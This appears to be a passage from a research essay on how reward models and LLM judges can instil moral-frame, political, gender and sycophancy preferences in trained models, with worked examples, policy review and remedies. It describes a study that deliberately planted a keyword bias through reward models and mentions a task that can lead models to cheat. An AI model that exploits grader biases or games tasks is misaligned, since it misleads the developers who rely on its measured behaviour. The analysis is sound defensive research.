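| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

On abortion, DPO moved the model a long way in either direction. It raised the probability of opposing abortion by 0.90, slightly more than it raised the probability of supporting it when the labels were reversed. These results don't fit Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance that was rare before.

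PPO barely changed this model, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In further runs, a stronger penalty reduced the drift and a weaker one allowed more. But the penalty in the main runs was already weak. With their *β* of 0.05, a reward gap of only 0.5 would multiply the odds of the preferred stance by about 22,000 in the optimal policy. If the reward model learned even that small a preference from such one-sided data, the PPO runs must have stopped far short of that policy.

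The settings also make it hard to compare the algorithms. DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times PPO's. SimPO used the same low rate as PPO and still raised support for abortion by 0.43, so the low rate alone can't explain PPO's results. PPO may also differ because it learns only from answers written by the model being trained. A model that usually declines to take sides rarely writes an answer opposing abortion, so the reward model has few such answers to reward. DPO learns directly from the opposing answers in the dataset.

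PPO also had much larger effects on models already trained on Alpaca. When the data favoured opposition, PPO raised the probability of opposing climate action by 0.42 and of opposing progressive economic policies by 0.54, and its effect was larger than DPO's on 8 of the 11 topics. However, the appendix lists shifts that are identical to two decimal places for a Llama model and a Qwen model on every topic, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. If either set is correct, PPO doesn't generally preserve the values from supervised fine-tuning.

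Bhatia and colleagues also misstate the effect of *β* in DPO when they write that a smaller *β* keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In the standard account by Rafailov and colleagues, *β* is the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller *β* lets the policy move further. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it the same way, and so do Bhatia and colleagues when they discuss PPO.

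They report that an experiment with several values of *β* confirmed their account of DPO. This may be because *β* also multiplies the size of DPO's corrections during training. Depending on the optimiser, a larger *β* could then move the model more in a short run, even though it allows less movement in the ideal result. A developer who wants to limit drift should therefore measure it directly at several values of *β*.

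### Frames could change when stances don't

*Value Drifts* measures which side a model takes, not the moral language it uses. If a model moved from defending immigration as compassion for refugees to defending it as freedom of movement, GPT-4o would label both answers supportive, so the measured drift would be zero. The synthetic answers also don't isolate moral language, because they take opposite positions and use different arguments.

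The small value gap in ordinary preference data is therefore weak evidence that training on such data doesn't change a model's moral frames. Bhatia and colleagues note that the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in features such as length, tone and writing style. Moral language may vary with these features, so a dataset could have a small gap in stance and a larger one in frame. A researcher could check by classifying the moral frame of both answers in each pair and then repeating the drift measurements with frames instead of stances.

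### Earlier leanings can survive balanced data

A developer who discovers an unwanted preference might try to remove it with more training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions that the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. The researchers wrote 25 paraphrases of each training question and built 11 datasets, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0% to 100%.

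They trained three pretrained-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, and four added DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

On questions that the training data covered, all five routes amplified the imbalance, so the majority group's view appeared more often in the models' answers than in the data. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last. Liu and colleagues suggest that once most of a model's answers agree, their rewards hardly differ, which leaves GRPO little signal to train on. Amplification was also weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

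The researchers tested whether a leaning could be undone by retraining Llama models that already favoured one party to varying degrees. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the leaning, however strong it was. DPO on balanced data barely changed it, and a model with an extreme leaning needed data in which the other party's answers were a clear majority.

The formula for the ideal policy predicts this result for DPO. In balanced data, neither party's answers win more often, so the reward gap is zero. The odds are then multiplied by *e*⁰ = 1 and don't change. By this reasoning, preference data that favors no moral frame would not correct a policy that already favored one. Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this directly, because the survey answers express positions with little moral language.

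### From biased labels to a biased policy

The most complete test of how labels affect a policy through a reward model concerns gender. Gaebler and colleagues, who also shifted models' political lean by changing the weights in a rubric, had a model recommend one of two jobs to a person, one done mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They varied only the person's name and pronouns.

They then corrupted the preference labels. Whenever the preferred recommendation went against the gender stereotype, they switched the preference with a set probability, and repeated the experiment at higher probabilities. An ordinary reward model trained on these labels scored a fixed set of candidate answers, and the policy learned to imitate the highest-scoring ones.

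The more labels Gaebler and colleagues switched, the more often the trained policy recommended the stereotypical job. The bias also appeared in film recommendations, which were not part of the training. A reward model can therefore pass a preference from its labels to a policy, which can apply it in a new domain. The prompts are well matched, but the preference concerns which job to recommend, so it changes the substance of the advice. The researchers also biased the labels on purpose, and a naturally occurring frame preference might be much weaker.

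### When a bias comes with better answers

A policy can also pick up a habit that nobody preferred, if the habit tends to appear in its better answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built this link into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse one that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.

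When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model learned to favour the word itself. On new pairs with similar content, it gave the version with "AI" the higher score in 76.9% of cases, by an average of 0.61 points.

Training with PPO or DPO raised the share of the policy's answers containing the word from 19.4% to almost 100%. With a gap of 0.61 and a *β* of 0.1, the ideal-policy formula gives a similar increase, from 19.4% to about 99%, even without the extra reward for better quality.

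Hahm and colleagues also trained a version of the model that linked "AI" to quality for all prompts, and selected among its answers with best-of-*n*. The table's last column shows what would have happened if answers containing "AI" had always beaten answers without it.

| Answers to choose from | Selected answer contains "AI" | If such answers always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
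| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The simple formula overstates the effect because an answer without the word sometimes won, but the selection was still strong. In other models, best-of-*n* amplified nine more biases, including populism (the claim that ordinary people are morally superior to elites) and militarism (praise of military strength and discipline as supreme virtues). These two are closer to moral frames than a keyword is, although they add moral claims to an answer instead of only rewording it.

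The amplification depended on how closely the word was linked to answer quality. When answers with the word were only slightly better, selecting among 16 answers instead of one raised the word's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without it were about equally good, its share did not rise. That case resembles a matched pair, but the labels did not favor the word itself, so a frame that annotators prefer for its own sake could still spread when quality is equal.

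Four public reward models unrelated to the original model also selected more answers containing "AI", although all four preferred the version without the word when the content was similar. Similarly, if a policy writes more carefully when it appeals to care, a grader with no frame preference could still make that frame more common. If a frame becomes more common during training, that is therefore not enough to show that the grader favours it, and the grader also needs a matched-pair audit.

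The effect was much smaller in ordinary models that had no built-in link between the word "AI" and quality. Hahm and colleagues trained two of them with PPO, using reward models fitted to the biased preference data. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in a Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in a Llama model. Whether normal training creates strong links between quality and a bias is still an open question.

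### Training a model on its own moral arguments

The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues comes closest to moral frames, because the policy wrote moral arguments and the reward depended on how good they were. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small Gemma 4 model argue each one from five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, care ethics and Kant's ethics of duty. The model wrote eight arguments for each combination of dilemma and framework, then judged them itself by comparing every pair in both orders.

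The policy's style changed in the direction that the judge rewarded. Among the style features that changed consistently, the judge most favoured words of obligation such as "must" and "should". Their use rose by about one standard deviation between the first and second passes through the dilemmas, but by only 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for answer length. Across the features, the correlation between what the judge rewarded and what changed was 0.61.

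The model learned to write in a more commanding way, but it does not seem to have moved towards an ethics of duty. It used more words of obligation under all five frameworks, and distinctively Kantian vocabulary became less common in arguments written from Kant's perspective.

The judge compared only arguments from the same framework, so the reward could not favour care over duty, and the experiment can't show whether training would pass on such a preference. It does show that a policy can learn a judge's preference for a style of moral language without being asked to use that style. The evidence comes from one small model that served as both policy and judge, so a separate judge might have rewarded something else.

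Training gave the model the new style without improving its moral judgment, though a developer who looked only at consistency would have concluded that the training had worked. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, the model changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted questionable assumptions in users' requests for advice slightly more often.

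### How much depends on the starting model

The formula for the ideal policy includes the model's starting probability. Suppose one model uses the care frame in 50% of its answers and another in 20%, and a developer trains both on the same reward with a gap of 0.5 and a *β* of 0.5. After training, the first uses it in 73% of its answers and the second in 40%. The reward multiplies both models' odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds stays the same.

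Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in a study of politeness. They trained Qwen and Llama models on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with either DPO or PPO, which gave eight combinations. At regular points in training, each model chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

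The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Training on UltraFeedback made the models give more weight to being informative, while training on HH-RLHF made them give more weight to kindness. But Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did under both datasets and both algorithms, and the two models did not converge. The exception was the balance between seeming informative and seeming kind, which became similar across all the models under PPO.

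Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback dataset or the algorithm. However, they started from versions of Qwen and Llama already trained to follow instructions, so some of the lasting difference between the models could come from that training. They also ran only one pass of preference training, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. Their study tested trade-offs between values, such as whether to tell a friend the truth about a cake, rather than choices between moral frames.

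Values may also persist inside a model without showing in its answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions, and concluded that alignment training had left the model's internal partisan structure intact. A policy that stops using a moral frame may therefore still be able to use it in other circumstances.

Some of the best evidence from commercial models points to supervised fine-tuning as a source of a model's values. Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but skipped the later stages, such as reinforcement learning. In an informal 2026 post, they report that the resulting models behaved much like the finished products on safety tests, which included moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless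 requests that look harmful, and a programming task that can lead a model to cheat.

The researchers caution that the result may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. Their tests also did not measure moral language. Reinforcement learning could leave a model's refusals unchanged but change whether it justifies them by appealing to care or to authority.

Even if supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values, graders can influence them, because developers can use graders to choose the training examples. Gaebler and colleagues' policies learned their gender bias from examples that a reward model had selected. A model can also pick up an older model's preferences by training on examples the older model wrote. WildChat's many neutral answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences, and Bhatia and colleagues' models became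 more neutral by imitating them. Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning would miss both influences.

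## When is a preference for one frame an error?

If a grader scores the care version of the lead-pipe advice half a point above the liberty version, a policy trained on those scores with a weak KL penalty can end up using the care frame almost every time. Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Under one standard, answers with the same content should get the same score. Under others, the score should depend on the reasons an answer gives, its accuracy, or the preferences of the people the grader represents. These standards lead to different conclusions about the lead-pipe example.

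### Equal content, equal scores

By the simplest standard, a frame effect is an error in the same way as a judge's preference for whichever answer it reads first. Both versions of the advice cover what the town should do, what it will cost and why lead is dangerous. If the score is meant to measure how good the advice is, the two versions are equally good and any gap between their scores is an error.

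The scale of training makes this argument stronger. A columnist who always appeals to compassion has only one column, and readers who dislike it can turn to another writer. A grader used in training can spread the same appeal through millions of conversations, although no user asked for it and no developer decided on it. People also can't challenge or defend this preference if they don't know it exists.

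However, the comparison with reading order is imperfect, because the moral sentence is part of the answer the user reads, while the user never sees the order of the two answers. If a resident asks whether the town may dig up her garden to reach a pipe, the liberty version comes closer to her concern, but a grader that scored both versions equally would give it no credit for that. Equal scores also don't guarantee a neutral policy, since they wouldn't correct a policy that already favoured care.

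A weaker version of the standard survives these objections. Scores should be equal unless somebody can give a reason for the gap and would be willing to put it in the annotators' guidelines or the judge's rubric. "It addresses what the resident asked" would be an acceptable reason, and "It sounds kinder" might be too, if the developer is prepared to publish it.

### Frames as reasons

A critic could object that the two versions differ in content, because a moral frame gives a reason and a reason is content. The loyalty ending implies that leaving the pipes in the ground would mean deserting one's neighbours, while the care ending implies nothing about what neighbours owe one another. A reader could therefore accept either ending and reject the other.

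Two answers that agree about these 1,800 pipes may agree about little else, because their reasons also point in different directions in other cases. If a village just outside the town boundary has lead pipes too and can't afford to replace them, a reader persuaded by the care ending has a reason to help, because the village's children are as vulnerable as the town's. A reader persuaded that the town "stands by its own" has less reason to help. If a homeowner with small children refuses to let the workmen in, the liberty ending gives the refusal some support, while the care ending counts against it.

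An answer that leaves out the moral sentence still has a frame. The shared opening gives a price and a medical harm, which encourages the reader to weigh one against the other. It doesn't mention who let the pipes stay in the ground for so long, or whether residents have a right to clean water. This plain style can pass as neutral because it is familiar. A grader could learn to favour it from data such as PRISM, whose annotators tended to choose answers with a neutral tone.

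This argument can excuse too much, because if every change of wording counted as a change of content, no gap in score between two differently worded answers could ever be an error. It also holds only if the grader is assessing the reasons. If a grader adds half a point for compassionate language regardless of the question, it isn't assessing the reasons. Some of the single-word results from Christian and colleagues look like this, such as the Gemma-based models' preference for loyalty words regardless of the question.

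An auditor could test for this by adding to the prompt that a town bylaw forbids residents from replacing their own pipes. Liberty would then be a much better reason for the town to act, so a grader that assesses reasons should narrow the gap or reverse it. If care still leads by 0.5, the grader is probably responding to the language.

### Accuracy and uneven results

Uneven scores don't prove that a grader is unfair. Suppose one party's politicians usually accept that human activity has caused recent global warming, and another party's politicians usually deny it. A grader that rewards accuracy will score the first party's statements higher. Making the two parties' average scores match would mean rewarding false claims or penalising true ones.

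The experiments by Fulay and colleagues seem to support this defence, since reward models trained only on facts mostly leaned left. But the experiments can't show that the left-leaning statements were more accurate, because many of those statements are recommendations, such as "employers should have to offer family leave", which can't be fact-checked.

The pattern across topics doesn't fit the defence well either. If accuracy caused the lean, it should be large on climate change, where the evidence strongly favours one side's usual claims, but it was much smaller there than on labour unions. The models may have known too little climate science for this to be a fair test, but in that case knowledge of labour economics probably doesn't explain their left lean on unions.

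A preference between frames is harder to justify by accuracy than a preference between positions, because matched pairs state the same facts. But accuracy still matters when a frame adds its own factual claim, as the liberty ending does about who imposed the pipes. If homeowners in fact chose lead because it was cheap, a grader is right to mark that ending down. The authority ending praises "the good order our elders left us", though those elders presumably left the pipes too. An auditor can rewrite such phrases and score the answers again to measure how much of the gap they caused, and accuracy doesn't justify whatever gap remains.

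### Whose preferences the grader represents

Reward models learn from people's choices, so it also makes sense to judge them like opinion polls, by how well they match the people they are meant to represent. If the residents prefer the care version, a reward model should score it higher, and equal scores are an error. By this standard, we can't tell from the texts alone whether a frame effect is an error.

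It is hard to say when a preference for one frame is an error because people disagree. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that disagreement between annotators often reflects real differences in values, and that preserving it should be an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in over 30% of examples and classed fewer than a quarter of those cases as pure annotation errors. Yet most of the major public datasets keep only one label for each comparison, either from one annotator or aggregated from several.

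An invented town shows what a single label can hide. Suppose 70% of residents choose the care version over the liberty version 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose it only 20% of the time. Over the whole town, the care version wins

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

of comparisons, so a reward model would learn a gap of 0.5. But the gap is about 1.39 for the larger group and −1.39 for the smaller one. The single score understates the first group's preference and gets the second group's backwards.

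The developer then has to decide how to serve both groups. If the policy starts with an even split between the two frames and *β* is 0.1, four reasonable aims lead to very different policies:

| Developer's aim | Share of answers in the care frame |
|---|---|
| Follow one reward model fitted to everyone | 99.3% |
| Match the town's overall choices | 62% |
| Do as well as possible for the worst-served group | 50% |
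| Use a separate reward model for each group | Nearly 100% for one group, nearly 0% for the other |

Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest measures for two of these aims: how closely a model's answers match the spread of human answers, and how much worse the model serves a minority than one built for that minority's preferences would. They also recommend publishing each annotator's choices so that developers can fit reward models to a mixture of preferences.

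With separate graders, someone has to decide which groups count and who belongs to each. Political party would be a poor guide to moral frames, because in experiments by Reinero and colleagues, most liberals and most conservatives named care as their top value. A grader that each user can adjust avoids sorting people into groups, but it may only give users the moral language they already like. The developer still has to choose a default for those who never change the setting.

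A more basic objection is that a popular preference can be bad. If most of the town liked an ending that blamed recent immigrants for the pipes, a representative grader would reward it. Supporters of representation therefore need another standard, such as accuracy, to limit what the grader rewards. They also need real preferences to represent, but some ratings come from annotators who have no view.

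Outsiders can rarely check whether a grader meets this standard. According to work that Xu, Santosh and Plank cite, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

Sometimes a developer can avoid the choice. Xu, Santosh and Plank point out that a divided court issues one binding ruling and still records the dissenting opinions. Similarly, a chatbot could recommend replacing the pipes and briefly give both the care reason and the liberty reason. However, a grader might score that answer differently because it would be longer.

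### Four verdicts on the lead pipes

Suppose again that a reward model gives the care version 2.1 and the liberty version 1.6.

| Standard | Is the gap of 0.5 an error? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Yes | A reason that the developer would put in writing |
| Frames as reasons | Perhaps not, because the fact about children supports the care reason | The gap stays the same when the facts favour liberty |
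| Accuracy | Yes, except for any part due to the claim that others imposed the pipes | Evidence about who chose the pipes |
| Representation | No, if the people represented choose care 62% of the time | A different population, or a divided one |

The standards conflict most when annotators really hold a preference but can't justify it. Suppose they chose answers framed around care because they found them pleasant to read. Someone who thinks the grader should represent annotators' preferences would accept the resulting score gap, while someone who thinks it should score the frames equally would not. More data wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the grader is for.

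People who hold different standards for error should still agree that some inherited preferences are errors. Suppose two reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, learned from the same comparisons, but the first prefers the care version of an answer and the second prefers the liberty version. At least one of them is wrong by every standard, because the texts, reasons, facts and annotators are the same for both. Nobody has reported such a reversal for full answers. But Christian and colleagues found in controlled runs that the base model affects how reward models rank single moral words. An auditor who found the same effect in full answers could call it an error without first deciding which standard is right.

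### What developers have committed to

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The 2025 version includes the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists both as user-level rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which means they are defaults that users can override.

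The Spec also bars models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting important perspectives, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. A user who asks about climate policy, for example, should get both economic and environmental arguments. A chatbot that justified every recommendation by appealing to care might break this rule even if all its facts were right, so the rule is closer to the idea that frames are reasons than to a demand for neutral wording.

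These rules describe how an assistant should answer a user. OpenAI has measured progress by testing how well its models follow the Spec on challenging prompts. Such a test can reveal a problem in the finished model without showing whether a grader caused it.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on wording. Fortune (2025) reported that the standing instructions for its Claude models tell them to use neutral terminology and avoid persuasive rhetoric and unsolicited political opinions. Claude should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view it is arguing against well enough that people who hold the view would accept the description. Besides giving these instructions, Anthropic trained Claude not to imply that one ideology is superior.

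Anthropic's constitution, a document of values and principles published in January 2026, comes closest to a commitment that applies to graders. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses it directly in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses. Ranking responses is a grader's job. If the ranking instructions specify neutral terminology, a grader's preference for it is no longer hidden.

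Written principles don't remove preferences that the principles don't cover. When Gaebler and colleagues built a reward from an Anthropic document of written principles, giving more weight to helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal. A developer has to test the grader's scores to find a side effect like this.

### US rules for AI that the government buys

The main US government standard, Executive Order 14319, applies only to federal purchases. President Trump signed it in July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports the order's statement that the government should hesitate to regulate how privately sold models work.

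Truth-seeking covers accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This ban doesn't seem to cover a frame preference that the developer doesn't know about, because such a preference isn't intentional. The principle also requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools, and an agency could interpret that requirement more broadly.

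In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), new contracts for LLMs must include terms on both principles. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as a summary of the model and its training, and give users a way to report violations. Agencies that want more can ask about training after pretraining and about the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. The memo gives no general rule for when truth-seeking and neutrality conflict, as they could if one side's usual claims were less accurate. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

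The contract language has since weakened. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma in its March 2026 draft. The June draft dropped the example but kept the principles, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause temporarily departs from GSA's ordinary rules, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to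 Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Without a clear definition, officials could judge the lead-pipe endings differently. One might see an appeal to freedom from imposed hazards as ideological and an appeal to protecting families as common sense, and another might think the opposite.

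The executive order still binds agencies despite the softer clause. On 20 October, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for applying both principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Whether the federal rules reach graders

Reward models appear to fall outside the order. The order defines an LLM as a model that generates natural-language responses to users' prompts, and a standard reward model returns a number. OMB asks agencies to consider applying its requirements to other kinds of model, but its examples are tools that generate images, voice or several kinds of media.

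An LLM judge does generate text. The OMB memo covers LLMs that an agency buys, whatever the agency uses them for, so it would apply to a judge bought to score grant applications. It would not normally apply to a judge that a developer uses in-house to train a chatbot, because the agency buys only the chatbot. The GSA clause also excludes most AI that contractors use only internally.

Agencies can still get information about such graders indirectly. When they request information about a vendor's training, they could ask for a matched-pair audit of the reward model. Under the GSA clause, a contractor must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. Retraining the model with a different reward model could be such a change. But neither document mentions graders, so an official would have to know to ask about them.

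Even the checks on finished models depend heavily on the vendors. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. If a vendor uses an LLM judge to do this, as Anthropic does in its own test of even-handedness, any frame preference in the judge could affect the evidence the vendor gives the government.

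## What reduces frame preferences in graders?

A developer who decides that a frame preference is an error can change the grader's training data, split its reward into separate criteria, or adjust its scores after training. Nobody appears to have tried any of these remedies on moral frames. The tests so far cover features such as length, jargon, flattery, political position and gender.

Simpler remedies have had little success. Describing a person in the prompt barely steered reward models, and judges marked down informal essays even when told to ignore style. Using a different base model or more preference data changed which moral words a reward model favoured but did not clearly make it neutral.

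### Training on counterfactual pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models put too much weight on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the study used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues to make 100 pairs of answers in which one answer had more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the study used the majority verdict.

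The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list.

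The remedy adds comparisons in which the answer with the feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They kept the other answer labeled as preferred. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and on ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, or 6.9 percentage points. The gap between how often reward models and people chose the answer with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the results varied by feature:

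| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The results for lists and sycophancy got worse because the training overcorrected. The reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did.

A grader's disagreement with the human majority can't fall to zero when people are divided. Suppose each person has a 62% chance of preferring the care version of the lead-pipe advice. A majority of three will then prefer it 68% of the time, so a grader that always chose the care version would still disagree with the majority in 32% of pairs.

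The pairs also don't hold content fully constant. In one of the paper's examples, the specific answer says exercise reduces visceral fat and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says it "helps with weight". People may have preferred the first because it contained more information.

### Building the pairs for moral frames

Overcorrecting a grader's preference for a moral frame would be a serious problem. If a developer rewrote only the rejected answers to appeal to care, the reward model could learn to penalise appeals to care. Each frame should therefore appear equally often in better and worse answers.

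To build such a set, the developer could start with two answers about lead pipes, one of which gets the cost wrong. A rewriter would then write a care version and a liberty version of each answer. This makes four possible comparisons between the accurate answer and the inaccurate one, and the accurate answer would win all four.

The Bradley–Terry model shows why balance matters. In training, the correction from each comparison is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the reward model gave to the actual winner. Suppose accuracy is worth 1 point and the reward model adds 0.5 for care:

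| Accurate answer | Inaccurate answer | Score gap | Chance given to the winner | Correction to the care preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Liberty | 1.5 | 82% | +0.18 |
| Liberty | Care | 0.5 | 62% | −0.38 |

The two corrections add up to −0.20, so the preference for care shrinks. Once the preference reaches zero, the corrections are +0.27 and −0.27, which cancel. If the developer used only the second row, the correction would still be −0.27 at that point, and the reward model would start to favour liberty. The two comparisons in which both answers share a frame don't affect the preference.

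A developer who wants equal scores for equal content could also include matched pairs of equally good answers and label them as ties. A developer who wants the grader to represent people's preferences would instead label each pair with the share of people who chose each version.

If the rewriter makes every care version warmer or longer, the balanced pairs will train the reward model to ignore that combination of care, warmth and length, and their effect on its preference for care alone will be uncertain.

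### Splitting the reward into separate criteria

Gaebler and colleagues, whose rubric reward came up earlier, used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria. They kept the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they needed for steering. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_{89} s_{89}$$

Each *s* is an answer's score on one criterion, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. To estimate the weights, Gaebler and colleagues gave the constitution to three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) and had each rank candidate answers. For each model, they found the weights that best predicted its rankings.

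The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Without separate criteria, a developer might have missed this and assumed that a model with the constitution in its prompt would rank answers by the constitution's principles.

Sycophancy is hard to score from one answer, because praise may be sincere. So the grader also saw a fresh answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how far the model's judgement had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. A second criterion covered movement in the opposite direction, so that a model couldn't improve its score just by contradicting people.

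Gaebler and colleagues then penalised both criteria and fine-tuned each model on the answers that scored highest. They asked the models to rate the same text after the user had praised it and after the user had criticised it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. It also narrowed the gap for written arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, which the researchers attribute partly to grading errors.

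They steered political lean in a similar way. An early version of the rubric had one criterion for political balance, which couldn't distinguish an answer that argued both sides well from one that argued neither. They replaced it with one criterion for liberal argument and another for conservative argument, then changed the reward to

$$r' = r + \frac{k}{2}\,\sigma\,(s_{\text{conservative}} - s_{\text{liberal}})$$

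where *k* sets the strength and direction of the change, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the original rewards for political answers. With *k* at 1, an answer that scores two levels higher on conservative argument than on liberal argument gains one standard deviation.

Raising *k* made all three fine-tuned models more conservative, including on seven groups of topics left out of training, such as abortion, guns and climate. Across the settings of *k*, Gemma and Qwen covered at least the full range of political lean found in the existing models used for comparison. These results don't isolate moral language, because the judge was told to consider an answer's position, framing, values and conclusions together. A change in position could account for most of the shift.

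A rubric could have a separate criterion for each moral frame, such as appeals to care or appeals to liberty. If the fitted weights differed, the developer could set them equal. But a grader that can't tell the care frame from good advice would still score the criteria wrongly.

### Which biases can a rubric learn?

A rubric can also block a bias that it cannot express. In the gender experiment described earlier, ordinary reward models passed the bias in their labels on to the policies. Gaebler and colleagues found that policies trained with rubric rewards changed little, even when every label favoured the stereotypical job.

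The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently because of their gender, but it doesn't record which gender benefits. So a weight on this criterion can reward or penalise unequal treatment, but can't directly reward recommending nursing to women and engineering to men. The labels could still have had an effect through other criteria that correlate with stereotypical recommendations.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The researchers fine-tuned the ordinary reward models only on 400 biased hiring comparisons. They fitted the rubric weights to 200 of those comparisons and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments, and the unaltered rankings would have limited how far the weights could move. Adding these rankings to the ordinary reward models' training would show how much of the difference comes from the rubric itself.

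The sycophancy and gender results suggest opposite designs for moral frames. Gaebler and colleagues could correct sycophancy because the rubric had a criterion for it, while gender stereotypes had little effect because the rubric had none for them. Adding a criterion for the care frame would make a preference for it visible, but would also let biased labels affect that criterion's weight. Omitting the criterion would prevent this, but the preference could still affect scores on other criteria, where it would be harder to detect. For example, one of the four criteria that the researchers used to increase helpfulness is "care grounded in the user's situation". A grader might score the care version of the lead-pipe advice higher on it, although all four versions pay equal attention to the resident's situation.

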